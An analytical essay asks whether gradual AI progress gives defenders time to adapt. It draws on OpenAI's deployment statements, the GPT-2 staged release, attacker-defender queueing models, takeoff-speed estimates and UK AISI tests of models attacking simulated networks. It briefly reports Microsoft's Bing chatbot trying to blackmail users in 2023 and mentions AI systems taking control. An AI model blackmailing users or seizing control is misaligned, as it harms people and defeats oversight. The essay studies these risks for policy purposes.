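# Does gradual growth in AI capability give society's defenses time to keep up?

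## The argument that gradual deployment gives society time

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), gradualism is the claim that many small steps in capability are safer than one large step, because society can adapt between them. The corresponding policy is incremental deployment, in which a developer releases each somewhat stronger system instead of waiting until a much stronger one is ready. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls this "iterative deployment" and has made the best-known case for it. If the argument is right, releasing a new model is itself a safety measure. Otherwise, frequent releases may give attackers new tools faster than anyone can prepare for them.

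The defenses that have to keep up are mostly ordinary ones, such as fraud checks at banks and laboratories that monitor for new diseases. Much of the vocabulary comes from software security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, such as to read private files. A patch changes the program to remove the flaw, but it protects only the people who install it, so most machines can stay exposed for months after a patch exists. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. People use most commercial models over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, and the developer can do none of these things once people have their own copies.

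### What OpenAI has argued

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans, would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, to adapt the economy and "to put regulation in place". Society could work out what it wanted while the stakes were still fairly low. Altman also argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so a developer would learn more by putting weaker systems into use than by planning without that experience. Humanity would then be less likely to face a problem it had to get right on the first attempt.

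But Altman also said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if deployment came to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. He expected the transition to go "pretty quickly in the final stages", even if it started slowly. This is in tension with the rest of the argument, because the time between steps would shrink just as the steps became most dangerous.

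Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) described a change in the company's view. OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to transforming the world. If that were so, a developer could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". The company said it might still limit a very risky model to trusted users, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself.

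By November 2025, OpenAI was presenting gradual adaptation as one of two possible futures. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described one view, in which AI is "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, and society gets a chance to adapt. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has not seen before. OpenAI conceded that society might then struggle to adapt in the "normal way" and that typical regulation might not do much either. For both futures, it recommended building an "AI resilience ecosystem" modeled on cybersecurity, which reduced risk to a level people could live with but never eliminated it.

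In 2023, Altman argued that a gradual transition would give society time for several things, including regulation. In the November 2025 statement, OpenAI argued that almost all deployments of then-current AI should carry minimal additional regulatory burdens. These positions are compatible, because a weak system may not need new rules. But a gradual transition helps regulation in the way Altman first described only if someone uses the time to write rules.

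### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is part of the dispute. GPT-2 was a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI announced it in February but published only a small version with 124 million parameters, citing the danger of malicious use. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1,558 million, later in the year. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that OpenAI spaced out the releases to leave time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

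OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) reported what the company had learned by August. Researchers at Cornell University had shown people news articles written by GPT-2 and selected by a human. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Software for detecting machine-written text was accurate in the low to mid 90s%, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need 99.9% or more. After six months, the danger was better understood, but there was still no adequate technical defense against it. More than five other groups had also told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. The delay kept the full-size model from the public only because none of those groups published their own full-size version.

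The feared wave of misuse did not come, and in 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of its "outsized caution" when it expected a sudden leap. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later headed policy research at the company, disputed this account. Brundage said that nobody had based the caution on a theory of sudden leaps, and that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. He worried more that treating past caution as a mistake whenever no harm follows would set a burden of proof under which a company keeps shipping until it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly argued that nobody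 knew in advance that no harm would follow, and that the staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still turn the model off.

Brundage seems to have the stronger argument about the history. But neither reading makes GPT-2 good evidence that defenses keep pace, because no serious attack tested them.

### Why not simply wait?

OpenAI has another reason for starting early. In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". A timeline is the time until AGI arrives, and takeoff is the period between the first AGI and much more powerful successors. Short timelines could slow takeoff by preventing what researchers call a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that the world has built but AI developers have not yet used. If research stopped for ten years while chip factories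 kept running, whoever then found the right method could run it at once on ten years' worth of accumulated hardware, and capability would jump. If developers push ahead now, each advance has to wait for new data centers, which take time to build and are hard to hide.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts part of this argument, agreeing for instance that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the overhang. But even if starting early does slow the takeoff, it could add less safety than having more years beforehand. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that Altman's business plans conflict with the argument, since it is odd for a company that fears a glut of computing power to create one. A later addition to the piece says that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. OpenAI could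 reply that chips in constant use are not an idle stock, but they would still be available to run any much more efficient method, which would make capability jump.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) objected in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that the argument, taken seriously, favors slower research. A developer who wanted society to adjust would release one system, then wait to release the next until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned what they could. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. In Alexander's view, nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them. He considered OpenAI gradualist only in that it did not work in secret and release everything at once.

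Alexander then tried to make a better argument for OpenAI, that perhaps a careful developer should keep its lead over careless rivals now and use it to pause later, when there are dangerous systems to study. He doubted this would work, because leads did not last. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it also weakens his alternative. If rivals catch up in months, one company's decision to wait gives society only months, unless the others wait too. The GPT-2 delay also depended on other developers waiting.

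### Three meanings of "gradual"

Alexander's complaint is about the intervals between releases. Others who call AI progress gradual mean something else, and the word covers at least three separate things:

- a smooth capability curve, meaning that the best systems improve without sudden jumps;
- small steps in release, meaning that each system the public gets is only a little stronger than the one before;
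- slow diffusion, meaning that a long time passes before a capability reaches everyone who wants it and they put it to use.

Any of these can hold without the others. Capability can grow smoothly and still grow very fast. If a developer's models improve every week but it releases one only every two years, the public sees a sudden jump. A developer that releases every week may still give each improvement to hundreds of millions of people on the same day. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems were that small. Mowshowitz counted GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible discontinuities.

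The fullest case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). It separates progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from their adoption. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool built on a new language model. The model is an advance in methods, the tool is an application, and adoption is the long process of getting law firms to use it. Benefits and harms arise at the last stage, adoption, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in society.

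They argued that each stage has its own speed limit. One limit is safety. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is known too late to be useful. Another limit is the time organizations take to adapt. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

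Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "deployment is not diffusion." Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of people using ChatGPT used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new capabilities now reach users instantly, which has removed a buffer that people had when computers and internet access were expensive. They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

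This is strong evidence about hospitals and factories, but much weaker about attackers. A criminal gang can adopt AI without waiting for a regulator or retraining a workforce, and a few early adopters can do a great deal of damage while average use stays low. Narayanan and Kapoor noted a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how such people use AI, and they left military AI out of their analysis. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. But the defenders work in the same kinds of slow organizations that took decades to make use of electricity, so slow diffusion may delay defense more than attack.

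### What society would do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It covers what people other than the developer can do once the capability is available. It excludes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and keeping it from the public, because those measures change the capability or its spread.

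They sorted the options by the point at which each one interrupts the path to harm. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that someone will give away a password. The company can avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend against the emails that do arrive by training staff to spot them and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can remedy some of the damage, for instance by having kept false documents on its servers so that a buyer can't trust what was stolen.

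Bernardi and colleagues thought adaptation would matter more over time because it would get harder to control how models are developed and used. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Bernardi and colleagues recommended staged release to give society more time, and wanted defenders to use the most advanced systems while the widely available ones were less advanced. They were not optimistic that society would adapt quickly, since countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

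### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for gradual deployment needs all of the following to be true of a given danger.

1. Each step reveals the next danger. A system too weak to do serious damage shows in mild form what a stronger one could do.
2. People notice the danger and recognize it as a warning.
3. Someone is both able and motivated to act on it.
4. The remedy arrives, and reaches the places that need it, before the danger spreads.
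5. Lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

The premises can fail separately. Microsoft's Bing chatbot revealed a problem when it tried to blackmail users in early 2023, but few people treated it as a warning. Alexander observed that nobody came to harm and everyone laughed it off. With smoking, the warning was plain and action still took decades. OpenAI itself hedged the premise that lessons carry over, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Mowshowitz went further. He thought it quite likely that safety methods would stop working at about the point where their failure became far more dangerous, since greater capability would cause both. If he is right, a long run of uneventful releases is little evidence that the next one will be safe.

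The fourth premise is the easiest to put into numbers because it compares two lengths of time. The first is what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability is clearly foreseen or shown at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Anthropic tried to use this buffer in 2026 by restricting access to its hacking-capable model Claude Mythos. The second is the defense lag, the time defenders need to notice a threat, decide what to do, build a remedy and install it everywhere it is needed.

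## Models of a race between attackers and defenders

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer came out of a dispute about how to prevent AI-assisted terrorism. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed a nonproliferation strategy to keep AI systems that could help with mass-casualty attacks away from malicious actors indefinitely. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure their model weights, and safeguards would stop the models from assisting attackers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agreed that the danger was real but thought the strategy would become less effective and more invasive every year, because the cost of any given capability keeps falling.

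A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at the time, or a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to know how close developers are to AGI has a frontier target, so it can watch the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, which get more expensive each year. Stopping a novice from hacking the power grid is a fixed-capability target. The first system that can help the novice may be very expensive to develop, but matching its performance soon costs far less, so the government has more people to watch every year. Toner compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land comes under scrutiny for the traces in the soil. She wrote that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

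Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost of a given AI result to two trends whose effects multiply. The computation that a dollar bought on AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better training methods also halved the computation needed to reach a set accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a fixed result about every six and a half months and cut it tenfold in under two years. The actual cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. The rate for hacking or biology could be quite different.

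Anyone who downloads a model's published weights or steals unpublished ones avoids even the reduced cost. In an interview with Wiblin in September 2025, Toner said that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models. The buffer against a thief ends when the theft succeeds.

These efficiency gains also help the leading developers, who get a stronger system for the same money. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. A leader could use its best model to find software flaws before anyone with a weaker model exploits them. A lead helps defenders less where performance has a ceiling, since followers eventually reach it too, and in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage even over a defender with better tools.

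The buffer can start earlier or end later. To end it later, Toner supported limited delays to a capability's wide availability, such as keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. To start it earlier, she wanted better forecasts of specific dangers. AI companies already run uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

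Gradual growth in capability helps most with this kind of forecasting, as long as somebody acts on the forecast.

Toner acknowledged that the buffer might be too short. Several new threats might arrive at once, amid economic or political turmoil. A new technique might suddenly make models already on people's computers much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Overhauling the security of power and water companies might be extremely difficult. She also left out the danger of AI systems taking control, where she was less hopeful about adaptation.

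### The lag against the buffer

If the buffer and the defense lag both start when a capability becomes foreseeable, defenders are safe only if the lag is shorter. If the buffer lasts 12 months and the lag is 18, attackers have the capability for six months before the defense is in place everywhere. If defenders wait four months before taking the warning seriously, that gap grows to ten months.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by a co-author of the adaptation framework, describes the defenders' work as a cycle of assessing the risk, finding a response and putting it into effect on the necessary scale. When steps must happen in sequence, their times add up, and the slowest step largely determines the total. Suppose that defenders take one month to notice a threat, three to decide what to do, two to build a remedy and 18 to install it. Halving the time for the first three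 steps would save three months out of 24, while halving the time for installation would save nine. Even if an AI system wrote a perfect remedy in an afternoon, the whole process would still take about 22 months.

The post's example of successful adaptation is the car. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until around 1970, then fell even as vehicle numbers kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drunk driving all helped. But this took decades, during which cars did not become several times more dangerous each year. Engineers could therefore expect a seatbelt designed for the crashes of one decade to work in the next.

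Defenders against AI may not be able to keep up. If attackers' capability doubles every *d* months, and there is a lag of *L* months between designing a defense and having it in place, attackers' capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during that lag. One measured doubling time, for the length of task that AI systems can complete, is 4.7 months. The table compares it with a doubling time twice as long. The shortest lag in the table, 43 days, is a measured time for organizations to install software patches.

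| Time from design to full installation | Growth, doubling every 4.7 months | Growth, doubling every 9.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 5.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 36 months | about 200 times | about 14 times |

A defense that takes six weeks to put in place will face attackers only slightly more capable than those it was built for, but one that takes three years will face considerably more capable attackers, even at the slower rate. The total growth over the lag is the same whether developers deliver it in three large releases or fifty small ones.

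The 4.7 months refers to the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A system that can complete a task 200 times as long does not therefore do 200 times the damage. Some very harmful attacks are short, and a criminal who breaks into more banks may still be limited by how much money he can launder.

The danger from growth during the lag also depends on the type of defense. A patch that removes a flaw stops attackers of any skill from using that flaw, and disconnecting a machine from the internet also works regardless of the attacker's skill. A filter trained to recognize last year's fraudulent emails may fail against slightly better ones. Growth during the lag is therefore much more dangerous for defenses that rely on outmatching the attacker than for those that remove the opportunity to attack.

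### When flaws arrive faster than fixes

The lag has been fixed so far in this section, but it grows when remedies have to wait for the same few people. Suppose researchers find 100 flaws a week in an organization's software and its staff can fix 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 1,040 after 26 weeks. That is about 17 weeks of work, so if the staff fix flaws in the order they were found, a newly found one waits about four months before anyone starts on it.

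A smoother rise in the finding rate does not prevent this. If the rate climbs steadily from 60 a week to 100 over a year, the average excess is 20 a week, and the backlog at the end of the year is again 1,040. It then grows by 40 a week, as it would after a sudden jump. The gradual rise gives the organization an extra half year before the backlog gets this large, but the benefit is temporary unless the organization uses that time to raise its capacity to 100 a week.

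*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) works out this condition for a network of computer systems. The backlog stays under control only if flaws that need action arrive, in the long run, more slowly than staff can fix them. False alarms and flaws that nobody can exploit do not count as arrivals, although somebody still has to sort them from the rest. If programmers added no new flaws, a burst of AI-assisted discovery would be a temporary shock, because it would eventually find all the existing ones. But organizations keep changing their software, which introduces more.

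When findings arrive faster than staff can assess them, dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. AI can also shorten the time attackers need to turn a known flaw into a working attack. If a fix takes 60 days and a working attack takes 40, attackers have 20 days to use it before the fix is ready. If AI halves the attackers' time to 20 days, they have 40 days, twice as long as before, even though defenders work at the same speed.

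Faghani simulated 260 systems with AI speeding up the discovery of flaws as much as tenfold. In a network built around a few hubs, doubling the capacity to fix flaws left risk lower than segmentation, which limits how far an intruder can move from one machine to others. At eight times the normal rate of discovery, the measure of risk was 0.66 with doubled capacity, 0.83 with segmentation alone and 0.62 with both. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that segmentation can do more than faster fixing in such networks. The simulation used invented data, so the numbers are not estimates for any real company.

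*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which attackers using a flaw attract more attackers until defenders discover and patch it. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity. Spare patching capacity is the rate at which defenders can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones arrive.

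In their example, each attacker attracts others at a rate of 0.40 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the group grows at 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at 0.25. They can patch at 1.0 and new flaws arrive at 0.8, which leaves spare patching capacity of 0.20. Each flaw is attacked 34 times on average. Suppose AI then doubles the rate at which each attacker attracts others, and also doubles the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. Spare patching capacity rises sixfold, to 1.20. Discovery rises only to 0.50, while the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55 because they still leave at the old rate. The attackers' growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate, so the average number of attacks has no upper limit.

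The supply of attackers is finite in practice. The model's average is infinite because a few flaws stay hidden for a very long time and are attacked an enormous number of times. In a second version, attackers lose interest in a flaw as it ages, and the average stays finite. The model is more useful for showing how sharply attacks rise near the boundary. If attackers in the original example speed up by 10% and defenders don't change, the formula gives about 246 attacks per flaw instead of 34. If they speed up by 12.5%, the average becomes infinite. This is a problem for gradualism because a small step in capability can cause a very large increase in harm, and a long series of harmless steps beforehand would not have revealed the danger.

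*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder answer to the same question. In its model, quadrupling the arrival rate of flaws, the speed of attack and the speed of defense left the backlog unchanged but raised successful attacks from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Because four times as many flaws were arriving, the share that attackers exploited stayed at about 41%. When only the arrival of flaws and the attackers sped up, that share rose to about 66%.

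In their model too, defenders with spare capacity were far safer than those who could just keep pace. When 100 flaws arrived per unit of time, defenders who could patch ten suffered 84 breaches, those who could patch 100 suffered 6.79, and those who could patch 200 suffered 0.29.

Yun and colleagues also fitted their queue to a record of 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects between December 2016 and May 2024. Very long repair times were more common in this record than in most such models, which assume they are extremely rare. An average lag can therefore look safe while many flaws remain open long after the buffer has ended. The repair times also end when a project fixes its own code, before any user installs the fix.

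In their simulated defense, an algorithm that moved effort to the times when it was most needed cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% on the same total budget. Models that assume a fixed capacity to fix flaws may therefore be too pessimistic about organizations that respond to a growing backlog, if any can reassign staff as freely as the algorithm moved effort.

### Why more effort can help attackers first

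Queue models describe what happens to flaws after defenders find them. Before that, attackers and defenders both search for flaws, and better tools help both. The usual term for which side gains more is the offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can change, and even reverse, as both sides invest more, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology.

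Their main software example concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a system contains *N* flaws and that each side finds flaws at random, one for each unit of effort. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, neither number being larger than *N*. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

With 100 flaws and ten units of effort on each side, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender happens to find one of the same ten, which leaves nine zero days, or flaws that only the attacker knows. With 50 units each, there are 25 zero days. With 90 each, there are nine again, and with 100 there are none. At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker has more to use when both search more. As effort keeps rising, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, and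 few zero days are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Even late in the process, an attacker who needs only one flaw can find one with little effort. When the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws, an attacker who finds ten can still expect one zero day. After the defender has found 99, the attacker has to find all 100 to expect one.

The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. A small army can't hold a whole border, so an attacker can gather its forces at a weak point and break through. As both armies grow, the attacker at first breaks through with more troops, but eventually the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, and the weak points disappear.

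Garfinkel and Dafoe give three conditions that are together sufficient, but not necessary, to bring on the defender's phase. The conditions are that enough investment lets the defender cover every point of attack, that fully covering a point stops attacks there, and that closing all the points brings the attacker's overall success close to zero. Missile defense probably fails the first condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting the missile it is aimed at, and each side fires ten, one missile gets through on average. If each side fires 100, ten get through on average. Adding interceptors and missiles at the same rate therefore lets steadily more missiles through, unless there are so many interceptors that they form a wall around the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

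For software, covering every point means finding flaws faster than programmers add them, whereas the simple formula assumes that no new flaws arrive. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws and outpace new ones, the balance would seem to favor defense decisively. They also noted that automation might help defenders sooner, because attackers and defenders using similar tools may find the same flaws, while people searching by hand tend to find different ones. A flaw that both sides have found is no longer a zero day.

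The model leaves out repair, the step that matters most for the defense lag. In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. But someone still has to write a patch and users have to install it, and publishing the patch can show attackers where the flaw is. A defender who had found all 100 flaws but fixed only 60 would count as safe in the model, even though attackers could still exploit the other 40. The defender needs enough capacity during its phase to repair flaws as well as find them.

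Their argument gives no particular reason to prefer gradual growth. If both sides improve together, the attacker's yield is highest when each has found half of the flaws. Slow growth could keep them near that point for years, while a sudden jump would carry them past it sooner. It helps more if the defender improves first. Suppose that both sides start with 20 flaws found out of 100, which gives the attacker 16 zero days. If only the defender gets a new tool and reaches 80, the attacker is left with four. Once the attacker also gets the tool and reaches 80, the number returns to 16, unless the defender has used the time in between to find most of the last 20. An adaptation buffer provides this kind of head start.

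### How fast is a slow takeoff?

All of these models compare rates, so "slow" needs a numerical definition. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed one based on economic growth, which the research group AI Impacts quotes in its discussion of takeoff. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of a powerful system is easier to build and would already have a large effect.

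Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff is useful because it is testable, but the growth it describes would be very fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to normal, doubling takes more than two decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so a takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. If a government took four years to pass a law during the four-year doubling, the economy would double in size before the law passed.

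The definition also does not test whether AI capability grows smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could advance steadily while remaining too small a part of the economy to show up in world output. For example, an AI sector might start at a thousandth of the economy and quadruple every year while everything else stays the same size. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when the AI sector is half as large as the rest of the economy. Total output has grown by only about 50% over the four years before that, so this takeoff is not slow by Christiano's test. Anyone relying on economic statistics for a warning would have missed most of the period in which AI was advancing.

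*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast but continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though its height changes only slightly from one millimeter to the next. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. He expected systems well beyond human ability within another year.

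Davidson's own summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gives a wide range for a similar measure, the time for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He put the chance that this would take less than three months at about 10%, less than a year at 25%, less than three years at 50% and less than ten years at 80%, and called these probabilities "very much in flux". His median estimate of about three years is roughly equal to the 36-month lag in the table above. At that pace, a defense whose design began when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks would be fully installed at about the time AI could automate all of them.

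### What models can establish

A model can show that a conclusion does not follow from a premise even if its numbers are unrealistic, because one consistent counterexample is enough. The backlog that reaches 1,040 after a steady rise shows that smooth growth alone does not guarantee that defenses keep up. The case of a defender who gets new tools first shows that better attacking tools do not necessarily lead to more successful attacks.

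Telling which case the world is in requires measuring the rates. Only Yun and colleagues fitted a model to a record of real flaws, and their data included the dates of discovery and repair but not of attacks, so they had to choose the attack rates themselves. None of the models include attackers who switch from well-defended targets to weaker ones. Such attackers would make average levels of defense misleading. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model covers a single round, so neither side has time to learn from the other. They guessed that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth.

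The two answers about equal acceleration differ because of one assumption about what AI speeds up. When AI sped up every process by the same factor, attackers exploited the same share of flaws as before. When it sped up attackers' recruitment but not the rate at which they moved on, an equal doubling of speed on both sides raised the average number of attacks per flaw from 34 to infinity. Both versions are mathematically sound, so choosing between them requires evidence about which parts of attack and defense AI has made faster.

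## Tests of how fast dangerous AI capabilities grow and spread

Some of the most detailed public measurements of AI hacking ability come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government. AISI tests models on a large set of separate tasks, such as finding and using a weakness in a single program, and on a small number of simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Both kinds of test measure only the ability to attack, not how well defenders keep up.

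### How long a hacking task AI can complete

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The researchers timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so that they could compare older and newer models. Under that limit, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

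In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 at the older rate. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were then well above both trends.

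It is hard to tell how far above, because the test had too few difficult tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. A 16-minute horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would take about 23 months to reach eight hours, but Mythos Preview came only seven months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison probably exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time and six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon. When AISI removed the token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon.

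The 4.7-month estimate looks fairly solid for the period it covers. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens this to 4 months. That doesn't look like a sharp break, but one extra model can't move such an estimate very far. AISI said it was unclear whether the two April models were an isolated departure from the trend or the start of a faster one.

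### Attacks on simulated networks

The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, has about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and a newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

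AISI then built harder networks. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for the hardest, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy had neither the weak defenses of The Last Ones nor its deliberate route for the attacker to find. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models started with no login details and received only a goal, administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

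| Network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

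EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. That model's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took five hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The result surprised the test's designers, who had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

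### Whether this record is gradual

How fast dangerous capabilities grow depends on whether one counts skills or completed attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with the same probability, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 95% reliability it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are not predictions, but they show how steady improvement at single steps can produce a sudden rise in completed attacks.

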